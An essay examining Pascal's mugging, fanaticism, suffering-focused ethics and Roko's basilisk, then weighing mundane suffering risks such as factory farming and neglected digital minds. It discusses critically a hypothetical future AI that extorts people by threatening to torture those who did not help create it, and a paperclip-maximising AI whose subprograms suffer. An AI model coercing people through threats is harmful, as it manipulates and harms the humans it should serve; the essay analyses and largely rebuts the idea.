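After 50,000 trades, the person predictably dies that night. There are only three ways to judge the series. On a *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, the final ticket is better than the first. On a *timid* theory, at least one trade is not worth making, even though the prize could grow without limit for a tiny loss of probability. The third option is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

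The simplest way to be timid is to put a ceiling on value. Suppose one coin toss offers ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second toss offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If ten billion happy years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, so the first toss is better. A ceiling also makes the value of helping people today depend on how much good there has already been in distant galaxies.

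Recklessness also has absurd consequences. One can construct a gamble with an endless series of ever larger and less likely prizes, which a reckless person would rank above every prize it could yield. Whatever they won, they would want to give it back and play again. Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity, because if they prefer a tiny chance of some huge finite prize to any modest prize that is certain, they must prefer the same chance of an infinite prize at least as strongly. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but instead uses nearly all its resources to look for infinite value, even as it grows more certain that none exists.

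In *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023), Tarsney argues that the intuitions against fanaticism can't all be satisfied in full generality. Eric Schwitzgebel is less troubled by the paradox. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), he treats decision theory as a tool that people may put down when huge values break it. His attitude is reasonable for someone facing a mugger, but it leaves open how large a value has to be to break the tool. A person who worries about s-risks needs to know that, because the stakes there are large too.

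### How suffering-focused premises lead to a basilisk

The devil's series can also be built with years of suffering instead of happy years. Each ticket then seems worse than the one before, since it threatens ten times as much suffering and is only slightly less likely to deliver it. If each ticket is indeed worse, a year of suffering for certain is better than a chance of less than 1 in 10²¹ of suffering for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. Someone who accepts this has a reason to make a definite sacrifice to avoid a threat that is almost certainly empty.

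A suffering-focused reasoner could get from there to a basilisk in five steps:

1. Preventing severe suffering has priority over other aims.
2. The amount of suffering that might occur has no evident limit.
3. Someone who tortures on purpose could produce more suffering from the same resources than any accident would.
4. Any probability above zero counts.
5. The worst punisher anyone can imagine should therefore govern what people do.

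Each of the first four has something to be said for it, but the conclusion needs more than they supply.

Giving suffering moderate priority makes little difference here. Someone who weights suffering tenfold multiplies the basilisk's expected harm by ten, whereas the two LessWrong users who estimated the danger disagreed by a factor of ten million. A lexical priority matters much more, but it may not override everything else. Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, points out that a person can rank extreme suffering above any amount of mild suffering while giving equally strong weight to premature death or violations of rights. Such a person might also accept duties other than minimising suffering, such as a duty not to help build a torturer.

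Beckstead and Thomas find it especially hard to believe in a limit to how bad things can get, because additional years of a bad life don't seem to become less bad. Capping value is therefore a less attractive solution for someone worried about suffering than for someone tempted by extra years of happiness. But there may still be a physical limit on how much suffering can occur. An AI in this universe would have finite matter and energy, and couldn't simulate anything like 3↑↑↑↑3 people. It could threaten that many only if known physics were badly wrong. One can't rule that out completely, but the threat would then depend on magical powers like those of Yudkowsky's mugger, rather than on what a future computer could do.

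An agent trying to cause suffering would plausibly produce more of it per computer than one that caused it by accident. But expected suffering also depends on how likely each agent is and how many computers it uses. Suppose deliberate torture produces 1,000 times as much suffering per computer as neglect, but neglect is 100 times as likely and would involve 1,000 times as many computers. Neglect then accounts for 100 times as much expected suffering.

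The most efficient torturer would also be a sadist, who wants the suffering for its own sake and has no reason to spare people who donated. Obeying would therefore not protect anyone from a sadistic AI, and the possibility of one is only a reason to stop people from building it.

**Any probability above zero.** Wilkinson's arguments give this premise real support, and many people who work on s-risks don't need it, since they think those risks are not especially improbable. However, the calculation should count only the difference that an act makes. Yudkowsky's mugger says that his killings depend on whether he gets the five dollars, but the basilisk has said nothing, so a frightened donor has to guess whether donating makes the torture more or less likely. People disagree about whether opposite possibilities like these cancel out. Balfour's mugger insists that they almost never balance exactly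 and that any remaining difference is enough.

Even if all four premises are true, the fifth step doesn't follow. Expected value depends on probability multiplied by harm, so a milder punisher may matter more than the most harmful one if it is sufficiently more probable. There is also no worst imaginable punisher, because one can always add another victim.

Infinite threats make the problem worse. Beckstead and Thomas note that people who are reckless about suffering will become obsessed with infinite suffering, just as people who are reckless about rewards become obsessed with infinite rewards. Roko's AI has finite resources, so it can threaten only finite suffering, which eternal damnation would outweigh. A reasoner who let the largest stake decide would therefore ignore the AI and worry about hell instead, much as in Pascal's wager.

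### Whether suffering-focused views are more exposed

Classical utilitarians, who count happiness and suffering equally, face the same threats of torture as suffering-focused people, but a mugger can also promise them bliss, as in Bostrom's story and Dyson's Wager. A strict negative utilitarian would turn down both offers, since neither reduces suffering. If both kinds of utilitarian add up harms without limit, a threat of torture puts them in much the same position, because the difference in how they weight suffering is trivial beside a number like 3↑↑↑↑3.

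Lexical views are more exposed in one respect, because the threat doesn't have to be large. A classical utilitarian can ignore a 1 in 10³⁰ chance that one person will be tortured. For someone who thinks no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering, it is less clear that she may. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, describes three rules she might follow, each with a drawback:

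| Which chances of extreme suffering take priority | The 1 in 10³⁰ threat | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any chance above zero | Outweighs any amount of happiness | Nearly every act carries some chance, so happiness never matters |
| Only certainty | Has no priority | Nothing is ever certain, so the priority never applies |
| Any chance above a threshold | Has no priority | The answer depends on how one groups the acts |

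To see the problem with a threshold, suppose it is one in a million and each of two enjoyable activities has a 0.9 in a million chance of causing someone extreme suffering. Each activity is permissible by itself, whether or not a person also does the other. But doing both is forbidden, because the combined chance is about 1.8 in a million.

Vinding accepts that small chances of extreme suffering count, but denies that this leads to absurd priorities. He would help a billion small animals that each have a 10% chance of being able to suffer extremely rather than a million larger ones that each have a 51% chance, because the expected number able to suffer extremely is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second. Nearly everything people do affects the chance of extreme suffering somewhere, including work on general knowledge or better political institutions. Someone with his view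 therefore compares these chances with each other instead of abandoning all other work for the latest one she has thought of.

This helps a good deal against the basilisk. Suppose a donor with a lexical view has $1,000 and thinks that giving it to the AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of sparing one person from torture. If she could instead use it for a 1% chance of sparing one person an agonising illness, that would do ten million times as much good by her own standard. The basilisk could still outweigh this by threatening more than ten million victims at the same probability, but then it needs a huge threat, just as it does with a classical utilitarian. The lexical view makes her unusually vulnerable only when the alternative is something like a holiday that does nothing for her ability to help others.

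Vinding also doubts that expected value should be anyone's only guide, because it works badly when the probabilities are unreliable. He would add other rules of thumb, though he still regards expected value as perhaps the main guide. His caution applies especially to the basilisk, because a one-in-a-billion estimate of its probability is extremely unreliable.

Giving up a suffering-focused view wouldn't necessarily remove the problem. Suppose a person is almost sure that value has a limit but allows a small chance that a reckless theory is correct. Beckstead and Thomas show that if she handles moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility across theories, and accepts that an option is better if every theory favours it, her own preferences must be reckless. The reckless theory, which puts no limit on value, dominates the sum however little she believes it. She can avoid this by acting on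 whichever theory she finds most plausible, but then she ignores all the others.

### Fear for oneself and concern for others

Roko's readers feared for themselves or their copies, while people who work on s-risks are mostly trying to protect others. The two groups can reach different conclusions from the same probabilities.

Refusing a long shot is easier to defend when only one's own life is at stake. The usual argument for maximising expected value is that it works out well over a long series of choices. The philosopher Bradley Monton replies that people live only once, and not for long enough to win very improbable bets. Wilkinson finds this reply quite persuasive for self-interested choices but weaker in ethics, because countless people make separate decisions that affect the world, and over enough of them even very long shots will succeed.

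That answer may suit medical research, where one unlikely project can succeed even if thousands of others fail, but it doesn't suit the basilisk. If a million people donate out of fear, their donations all depend on the same AI existing and carrying out the same policy. If that never happens, all the donations are wasted.

Concern for others also makes a person easier to threaten, which is why Yudkowsky's mugger can threaten to harm strangers. An altruist will be moved by the torture of anyone, so she can't protect herself by insisting that she is the original and not a copy.

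On the other hand, an altruist has to count everyone the AI would hurt. Suppose there is a probability *p* that the AI will exist and torture everyone who refused to help it, and that *N* people have refused, including her. If she gives in, she spares one victim, which lowers the expected number by *p*. But the demand is for help in creating the AI. If her help raises the probability of its existence by δ, it adds about δ*N* victims. Giving in reduces the expected suffering only if

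*p* > δ*N*.

If 100 million people have refused, her help does more harm than good when it raises the AI's chance of existing by more than one part in 100 million. The result is the same if the AI tortures a thousand copies of each person who refuses, because the harm and the good grow by the same factor.

A selfish donor would ignore the other victims and might still pay. The threat works on an altruist only if her help makes almost no difference to whether the AI exists, but then it is hard to see why the AI would threaten her.

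## Whether opposite threats cancel and larger threats are less credible

Someone can accept expected value as a guide and still dispute its inputs. Obeying the basilisk might be as risky as refusing, since other imagined punishers could demand the opposite. Or a threat might become less credible as fast as it grows, so that adding victims doesn't raise the expected harm.

### Rival gods and rival basilisks

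A classic objection to Pascal's wager is that it works equally well for other gods. The eighteenth-century philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could use the same argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* illustrates this with a choice between Yahweh and Allah. If each would reward his own worshippers for ever and punish the other's, the wager gives no reason to worship one rather than the other.

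Some of Pascal's defenders reply that people still have a reason to believe in some god or other. But there might be a god who punishes self-interested belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mentions a "perverse master" who punishes people for wagering on him and rewards those who don't. Other defenders would rule out the least plausible gods before wagering on the rest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it seems irrational to dismiss a possibility for being unlikely when the stakes are high enough. Philosophers still disagree about how much the many gods objection achieves. Duncan, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, rejects its most ambitious version but revives it in another form.

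The basilisk faces the same objection. In the recent LessWrong thread about acausal extortion, one user imagined two AIs that hate each other, one of which would torture people for helping the other. Suppose AI A and AI B would each torture everyone who didn't help to build it, while AI C would torture anyone who gave in to a threat:

| | A is built | B is built | C is built |
|---|---|---|---|
| She helps A | Spared | Tortured | Tortured |
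| She helps B | Tortured | Spared | Tortured |
| She helps neither | Tortured | Tortured | Spared |

If A and B were the only possibilities, helping neither would be the worst choice. C corresponds to the god who punishes self-interested believers.

The user who feared the basilisk replied that the possibilities aren't symmetrical, because a future AI is more likely to want to exist than not. This reply has some merit, since an AI with almost any goal can pursue it only if it exists. But A, B and C might all want to exist, and a donation that helps one could hinder the others. The defender also needs to show that the AI would torture people who didn't help, which doesn't follow from its wanting to exist.

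People who have taken such threats seriously disagree about what the punisher wants. LaSota feared punishment for trying to save the world, while Roko feared it for doing too little. By Roko's account, a small donation made out of fear might be worse than ignoring the subject.

### How closely the threats would have to balance

It is easy to think of opposite threats, but much harder to show that they cancel. Suppose the torture would be 10³⁰ times as bad as the cost of obeying. Let *p* be the probability that refusing leads to the torture, and *r* the probability that obeying leads to equally bad torture by some rival. Obeying has the higher expected value if

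(*p* − *r*) × 10³⁰ > 1,

which means that *p* has to exceed *r* by only 10⁻³⁰. If both probabilities are around one in a million, they would have to agree to about 24 significant figures before the donor could safely ignore the difference. Nobody can estimate the behaviour of a future AI that precisely.

Yudkowsky argues in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) that an exact balance between opposite possibilities would not last. Suppose a mugger who is given five dollars is exactly as likely to save a vast number of people as to kill them. Once he says he will save them, his words are at least slightly better evidence for one possibility than for the other. If enough lives are at stake, that slight difference determines what to do.

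One response is to act on any difference between *p* and *r*, however small. Suppose a donor finds an argument that makes *p* larger than *r* by 10⁻²⁹. Obeying is now worth 10 units to her and requires giving up only 1, so she obeys. The next day she thinks of a reason to raise *r* by 10⁻²⁸, so she should be willing to give up as many as 90 units to undo what she did. Her decisions would depend on whichever far-fetched argument she had considered last.

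The other response is to treat the balance as indeterminate. She might say only that *p* − *r* lies between −10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁹. Ignoring what she gives up by obeying, the expected benefit then lies between −10²¹ and 10²¹ units, so the calculation doesn't favour either choice. Hájek and Jackson include imprecise and undefined probabilities among the complications they examine in Pascal's wager. This response allows her to refuse but doesn't require it. She could compare the worst cases to settle the matter, but she would then need enough precision to know whether the highest reasonable value of *p* was greater than that of *r*.

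Hiller and Hasan (2023) defend cancellation in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They accept that one far-fetched outcome may in fact be more likely than its opposite, but argue that, given what Pascal has reason to believe, the far-fetched outcomes of paying have no greater total expected value than those of refusing. The mugger misleads Pascal by drawing attention to only one set. They add that the mugger's request is evidence against his story, because someone with magic powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet.

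Their point about attention explains much of the basilisk's appeal, since Roko's readers heard about one punisher in detail and nothing about its rivals. But it doesn't show that the two sides are exactly equal. Having no reason to favour either side doesn't give us a reason to think they match to 24 figures, so it seems more accurate to call the balance indeterminate. The donor can then decide on grounds she knows something about, such as what else her money could do.

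In the EA Forum discussion *Pascal's mugging and abandoning credences*, someone asks why cancellation doesn't also apply to efforts to reduce existential risk, since halting biotechnology research, for example, might backfire. One reply is that some claims are more plausible than their opposites. Preparing for pandemics, for instance, is more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. Hiller and Hasan make a similar point about stepping away from an attacker. The chance that he strikes in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but stepping back lowers all of these chances together without creating a matching set of dangers.

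The same applies to a mundane s-risk if people understand its causes well enough to say whether an intervention would raise or lower the risk. Suppose a law has a 3% chance of preventing mass suffering and a 1% chance of causing an equal amount. The possible backfire removes a third of the expected benefit, but the law is still worth having, and nobody needs to know either probability to 30 decimal places to see that. Cancellation does weaken the case for an intervention when its effect on the risk is unclear. Reducing the risk of extinction, for example, might increase s-risks, because more beings would survive to suffer.

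### The leverage penalty

Yudkowsky prefers a solution from the economist Robin Hanson, which assigns large threats a lower prior probability. Very few people can each decide the fate of a vast number of others, because each would need a separate group that large.

Suppose *T* people will ever live, and the fate of each depends on at most one decider. If every decider controls the fates of *N* people, there can be at most *T*/*N* deciders. Someone who knows nothing yet about her place in the world should therefore give herself at most a 1 in *N* chance of being one of them. Yudkowsky allows for chains of up to ten deciders, and for up to ten occasions that settle each person's fate, which raises the limit to 100/*N*. The expected number of people whose fate she controls is then at most

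*N* × 100/*N* = 100,

whether the mugger names a thousand victims or 3↑↑↑↑3. This is called a leverage penalty. It also covers a threat to torture one person for an immense time, if one counts years of life instead of people.

Even with the penalty, the total expected harm would be infinite if threats to *N* people, *N* + 1 people and so on could each add a similar amount. Yudkowsky therefore combines the penalty with the formal version of Occam's razor described earlier, which gives most huge numbers a very low probability.

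He mainly worries that someone who applied the penalty could never discover that she really could help a vast number of people. He imagines a mugger who offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeroes). When the target refuses, the mugger tears open the sky. She still refuses, because overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take around 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence, far more than a human brain can receive.

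The penalty would also require her to reject good science. A colleague might show her simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data, but also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, and therefore that people alive today could affect that many. She would have to conclude that the equations were wrong because of that implication.

Yudkowsky found a partial answer. If the fire in the sky is a billion times more likely when the mugger is honest, seeing it raises the probability of his story from 1/*N* to about a billion divided by *N*. With *N* lives at stake, she can expect to save about a billion lives for five dollars, so she should pay. Her decision now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number the mugger names. Yudkowsky was still uneasy that she would pay while practically certain that it would do no good. If he saw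 the sky open himself, he would conclude that his initial probability had been too low. He couldn't see a better way to assign probabilities, but called the problem wide open.

Kaas (2013), in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, objects that Hanson's argument depends on a disputed view of how people should reason about their place in the world. Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that this view is mistaken, and that the mugger's story would then have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰. The story's overall probability is at least 1 in 10²² no matter how many victims the mugger names, so he can make up for the low probability by naming more.

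The essay *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* says that the most promising way to justify keeping one's wallet is to be extremely confident that the mugger is lying or mistaken. It acknowledges that a penalty on large stakes would still permit some long-shot gambles.

The penalty is much easier to overcome when the stakes fit inside the known universe. Yudkowsky supposes that the future could contain about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that its course depends on the roughly hundred billion humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is about 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and the eyes send the brain around a million bits a second. Looking around an ordinary room on Earth is therefore enough, provided that very few other beings ever have the same experience.

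So the leverage penalty barely weakens the case for preventing mundane s-risks, unless we take seriously the idea that we live in a simulation. If simulated people with experiences like ours outnumber the originals by 10²⁰ to one, each person's expected influence on the future falls by about the same factor.

The leverage penalty doesn't rule out Roko's AI either. The AI would have far fewer than 3↑↑↑↑3 victims, and evidence that someone lives early enough to affect s-risks is also evidence that she lives early enough to affect the AI. The penalty helps more if the victims are copies of the target. Suppose the AI makes *N* copies who share all her experiences, and will torture them all if the original refused. Only one of these *N* + 1 people is the original, so if the target thinks she is equally likely to be any of them, she can expect to save *N* × 1/(*N* + 1) copies by obeying, or slightly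 less than one. A copy that the AI will torture for its own refusal still has a reason to be afraid, because the penalty has almost no effect on a threat to one person.

### Pulling rough estimates towards the prior

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains his distrust of extravagant claims by comparing them with online reviews in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). A restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars is probably not as good as one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. A website that ranks beers allowed for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's total, all at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with a single five-star review scored 3.78, while one with a hundred five-star reviews scored 4.88.

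Karnofsky applies the same idea to good deeds. Suppose a donor's experience suggests that the value of her actions follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is her prior, or what she believes before seeing any estimate. Someone then estimates that a particular action is worth *X*, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is *s*. Bayes's rule tells her to average the prior and the estimate, giving each a weight of one divided by its variance. Since the prior's mean is 0, the result is

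*X*/(*s*² + 1).

If the estimate is 10 and its error is 1, she should expect a value of 5. If its error is 10, she should expect only 10/101, or about 0.1.

In a mugging, the estimate is so rough that its error is about as large as the estimate itself. Setting *s* equal to *X* gives *X*/(*X*² + 1), which is slightly less than 1/*X*. Beyond a certain point, the more the mugger promises, the less his offer is worth. By contrast, people who try to be careful by assuming that a claim is 99.99% likely to be worthless can still end up with a large expected value:

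| Claimed value | After a 99.99% discount | After Karnofsky's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 |

These results depend heavily on using a normal prior, or bell curve. Kaas points out that a normal prior makes a value ten standard deviations from the mean about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so it practically rules out extreme values before anyone looks at the evidence. He cites the researcher Carl Shulman, who notes that vaccination in poor countries saves lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities in rich ones. Under a normal prior, such a finding would have been almost impossible. Shulman also observes that if humanity survives for a very long time, some efforts to protect it must be immensely valuable. Someone with a normal prior would have to conclude that humanity won't survive that long,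 simply because most charities achieve modest results.

With other priors, what matters is how quickly large values become improbable. If the chance of a value of at least *X* falls faster than 1/*X*, larger claims contribute less and less to the expected value. If it falls more slowly, they contribute more and more. Kaas gives an example of the first kind, in which the chance is (10/*X*)¹·⁵ for values above 10. Replacing the exponent with 0.5 gives a much heavier tail:

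| Value *X* | Chance of at least *X*, exponent 1.5 | Chance × *X* | Chance of at least *X*, exponent 0.5 | Chance × *X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

With the heavier tail, the expected value is infinite even before anyone makes a claim, so the argument for paying the mugger succeeds again. The formal version of Occam's razor has the same problem unless something else limits it. Karnofsky would reject any prior with such strange consequences. Kaas replies that people should base a probability on how they think the world works, and can't choose it just because it leads to sensible decisions.

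A bell curve also describes a threat poorly. In a comment on Karnofsky's article, the philosopher Toby Ord says that the correct distribution for Pascal's mugging is not even log-normal, a common alternative that allows for more extreme values. The basilisk's threat is close to all-or-nothing, since the AI either will or won't torture people for refusing. Its expected harm therefore depends mainly on the probability that the threat is genuine, and Karnofsky's formula can't supply that probability. His broader advice still applies, because someone with almost no evidence for an enormous estimate shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

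That advice also weakens the case for work on mundane s-risks, because estimates of what such work achieves are very rough. A donor should lower them unless the people who made them have already done so. But a lowered estimate may still be a large part of the original. MIRI paid for Kaas's post and had an obvious interest in the answer, but his examples are sound. When someone meets an acquaintance in a foreign country, the odds against it being that person may start at billions to one, yet a good look at their face is enough to overcome them. Kaas also describes a programme that ruled out an imminent collision with an asteroid large enough to cause human extinction, at a cost of roughly $100 million. The chance of such a collision was only about one in a million per century, but astronomers had good evidence for that figure and could check the sky.

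Independent evidence reduces the correction. In Karnofsky's model, one estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is worth about 0.1 after adjustment. A hundred independent estimates of the same quality that average 10 have a combined error of only 1, so the adjusted value rises to 5. Researchers who study neglect, exploitation or war can look for evidence of this kind in many places. People who fear the basilisk can find many articles about it, but most repeat the argument Roko posted in 2010.

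## Suffering risks that arise by familiar causes

The basilisk's threat is real only if a future AI wants to punish people for their past donations and does so even when it gains nothing. Mundane s-risks require no such motive. People already cause suffering on a large scale because preventing it costs more. They or their machines might continue to do so with far more power and far more victims.

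### Daniel's contrast with Pascal

In a 2017 talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel said his main point about the probability of s-risks was that the argument is not Pascal's wager. Pascal took his idea of hell from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books, and had no defensible way to show that this hell was more likely than a rival one. People who study s-risks start from scientific theories and what they know about how the world works, then ask how the future might unfold. Daniel grants that a great deal remains uncertain, but thinks this kind of reasoning could, in principle, show that s-risks are not negligible.

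Daniel thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the risk of a universe full of suffering. One objection is that such a specific outcome is unlikely unless someone aims at it, and Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering. But factory farming and most wars did not begin with anyone who valued suffering for its own sake. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might create worker programs that learn from pain, much as people learn not to touch a hot plate.

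Daniel also rejects the argument that people should prevent s-risks because s-risks are the worst risks and preventing the worst risks is the best thing to do. That reasoning would lead directly to a focus on basilisks. He objects that it also matters how likely a risk is, whether anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying.

Daniel is less convincing when he discusses the feeling that s-risks are absurd because humans haven't even reached Mars. People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, so he thinks they underestimate events that have never happened. That may be true, but the same argument would apply to the basilisk, which has never happened either. The bias justifies looking at the evidence but not raising the estimate.

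A more recent essay, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, gives four reasons to take s-risks seriously. Vast suffering could come about in many ways. The mechanisms have already caused mass suffering. New technology keeps increasing what people can do to other beings, as it did when trains, electricity and nuclear fission transformed warfare. And the future population could be enormous.

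The last of these mostly affects how bad a disaster would be, though it also makes a disaster more likely to count as an s-risk. If 10 quadrillion people lived in the future and one in 10,000 had a life of torment, that would be a trillion people, about ten times as many as have ever lived. Technology can also prevent suffering, as the essay acknowledges, so the case depends mainly on the familiar mechanisms and how many of them there are.

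### Factory farming on a larger scale

Factory farming could lead to an s-risk in five steps:

1. People want a product, and the cheapest way to make it causes suffering.
2. The victims have no say, and the people who benefit give their suffering little weight.
3. Growing demand and better technology increase the number of victims.
4. The practice spreads until the suffering vastly exceeds all that has occurred on Earth.
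5. Nobody stops it in time.

The first three steps have already happened. Baumann observes that people faced with a problem usually adopt the most economical solution, whether or not it involves a lot of suffering. DiGiovanni reports that farms killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020. The human population roughly doubled over that period, so the number killed per person about tripled. DiGiovanni gives slavery as another example. Apart from punishments, slaveholders mostly allowed suffering because they gave their victims so little moral consideration, not because they set out to cause it.

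The fourth step is much less certain. Assuming the annual number rose steadily, farms killed about 2 trillion land animals between 1970 and 2020. At the 2020 rate, farms would need nearly 3,000 years to kill a hundred times as many. The comparison also has to include wild animals, which have been starving and eating each other for hundreds of millions of years. Farming on Earth would therefore probably never become an s-risk, though farming on thousands of planets might. But raising animals is an expensive way to feed settlers on another planet, and anyone who could get there could probably grow meat without animals.

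People may also end practices that cause great suffering. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, thinks cultured meat could quite possibly make factory farming obsolete within a century, though he is far from sure. People have widened their moral concern before, and slavery, once legal across much of the world, is now illegal almost everywhere.

Baumann still considers factory farming a bad sign. When people became able to produce meat on an industrial scale, they did so with little regard for the animals. If cultured meat replaces farms because it is cheaper, that will not show that people would behave better next time. He worries more about the same pattern recurring with artificial minds than about people farming chickens in space. Artificial minds would be far easier to multiply than chickens.

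### Artificial minds whose suffering goes unnoticed

Daniel worries that the first sentient machines might be "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in written language. People might create huge numbers of them and cause them to suffer without noticing.

The most detailed evidence about the steps involved comes from *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), an early 2025 survey of 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. Caviola and Saad defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those whose capacity for happiness and suffering was at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

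| Step | What respondents expected |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible | Median probability of 90% |
| Someone creates them | Median probability of 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 73% at any time |
| They become numerous | A combined capacity for welfare equal to a billion humans' within five years of the first |
| Their lives are bad | 20% of respondents expected their overall welfare to be negative |
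| People fail to notice | The public would significantly underestimate their capacity for welfare |

For the last three rows, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040.

Digital minds could become numerous quickly because software is easy to copy. *Digital Minds*, by Mogensen, Saad and Butlin, adds that electronic circuits are much faster than neurons, so a digital mind might experience many lifetimes in a few hours. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, Knutsson (2025) regards the ability to create vast numbers of beings as a basic risk factor for s-risks. If the number of beings were fixed, their lives could still be long and horrible, but the number who could suffer would be limited.

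The respondents disagreed about whether these lives would be bad. Pessimists mentioned painful training, monotonous work and developers who care only about usefulness. Optimists replied that developers might design digital minds to enjoy their work, since happier ones could be more productive, and that digital minds might be able to alter themselves to avoid suffering. On average, the answers were slightly positive. Only 52 people answered this question, so the 20% who expected a bad outcome were about ten people, and their share should not be read as a 20% chance of that outcome. Overall welfare might also be positive even if many digital minds suffered severely, for example if 900 million were content and 100 million were in agony.

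Digital minds might be able to speak up for themselves. Most respondents expected a sizable number of them to claim consistently that they were conscious or deserved legal protection. But the median respondent expected only 10% of digital minds to have been built for conversation with people, and only 37% to result from a deliberate attempt to create a digital mind. A system that routes parcels through a warehouse might have no way to complain, and its makers might never think to ask whether it was suffering.

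*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) ranks AI suffering as the most significant of four major risks. It considers the danger greatest if AI systems are conscious, whether or not people recognise it. Recognising that AI systems can suffer might not be enough to prevent their suffering, since battery cages still exist even though most people already believe that hens can suffer.

The survey is limited evidence of an s-risk. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The median probability of digital minds by 2040 was 50% among experts on AI research and policy, but only 15% among the seven professional forecasters. A combined capacity equal to that of a billion humans is also smaller than that of the people alive today, so the number of digital minds would have to grow enormously before their suffering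 could become an s-risk. Whether computers can be conscious also remains an open question in philosophy, and if they can't, this route to an s-risk doesn't exist.

### How much the number of routes helps

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that such doubts apply to only some of the routes. Even if digital minds were impossible, farmed animals and people under a permanent dictatorship could still suffer. The Center also argues that even if each route is highly improbable, the chance that at least one leads to disaster is significantly higher.

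How much higher depends on the individual probabilities. If there are ten independent routes and each has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%.

If each has a chance of 10⁻¹² instead, the total is only about 10⁻¹¹, and it would take about a million such routes to reach one in a million. Adding routes therefore raises the total much only if there is already some evidence for each of them, so imagining ten different basilisks with no evidence for any adds little.

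The calculation also assumes that the routes are independent, which they are not. Nearly all of them require civilisation to survive and technology to keep improving, and many require Knutsson's ability to create vast numbers of beings. The table shows how much this can matter for ten routes that each have a 1% chance:

| How the routes are related | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 10% |
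| Independent | 9.6% |
| All need a condition that is 50% likely, and each then has a 2% chance | 9.1% |
| All need a condition that is 2% likely, and each then has a 50% chance | 2.0% |
| All happen together or not at all | 1% |

If several routes to large-scale suffering depend on the same condition, their combined probability cannot exceed the probability of that condition, however many routes there are. This limit matters little unless the condition is improbable. Space settlement might be such a condition for some routes, though Baumann thinks that even a future confined to Earth could contain vast numbers of sentient beings.

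A single safeguard can also reduce several risks, so the essay's claim that people would have to avoid disaster on every route may make the task sound harder than it is. For example, if people came to care about all sentient beings, both factory farming and the neglect of digital minds would become less likely.

Writers can also easily count one route several times. A writer could divide the neglect of digital minds into neglect by companies, governments, armies and scientists, then give each a 1% chance because that sounds cautious. The total would rise to nearly 4% without any new evidence. Baumann's FAQ, by contrast, says that unforeseen scenarios may account for a significant share of the danger. He may be right, since few people in 1900 could have described a modern chicken farm. But nobody can examine the evidence for an unforeseen route, so it is hard to say how much to add for it.

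### How small a probability is Pascalian

People often call an argument Pascalian simply because the probability in it is small. Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risks, objects to this habit in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*. He has heard people say that they must be falling for Pascal's wager because they put the risk they work on at only 1 in 1,000. He replies that people routinely take precautions against much less likely events:

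| Event | Lewis's rough probability |
|---|---|
| An engine fails during a typical airline flight | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| An engine failure causes a fatal crash | Less than 1 in a million flights |
| One vote decides an election with 10 million voters | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| An asteroid causes a global catastrophe | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million per century |

Airliners are designed to reach a nearby airport if an engine fails, and pilots plan before each flight for a failure during take-off. Most people consider this prudent. Lewis therefore suggests that worries about Pascal's mugging are misplaced for any risk with a probability of at least one in a million. He calls this threshold very conservative, and allows that a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ may need different treatment. A precaution against a risk above the threshold can still be a waste of money, but people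 should decide that by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Lewis himself points out that whether a risk reaches the threshold can depend on how it is divided up. He estimates that crossing a British road once without looking carries a risk of serious injury of about 8 in a million. Someone who did it every day for 60 years would have about a 16% chance of serious injury. If the threshold were slightly higher, looking both ways would seem Pascalian on each occasion but obviously sensible over a lifetime. He concludes that a risk should count as ordinary if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

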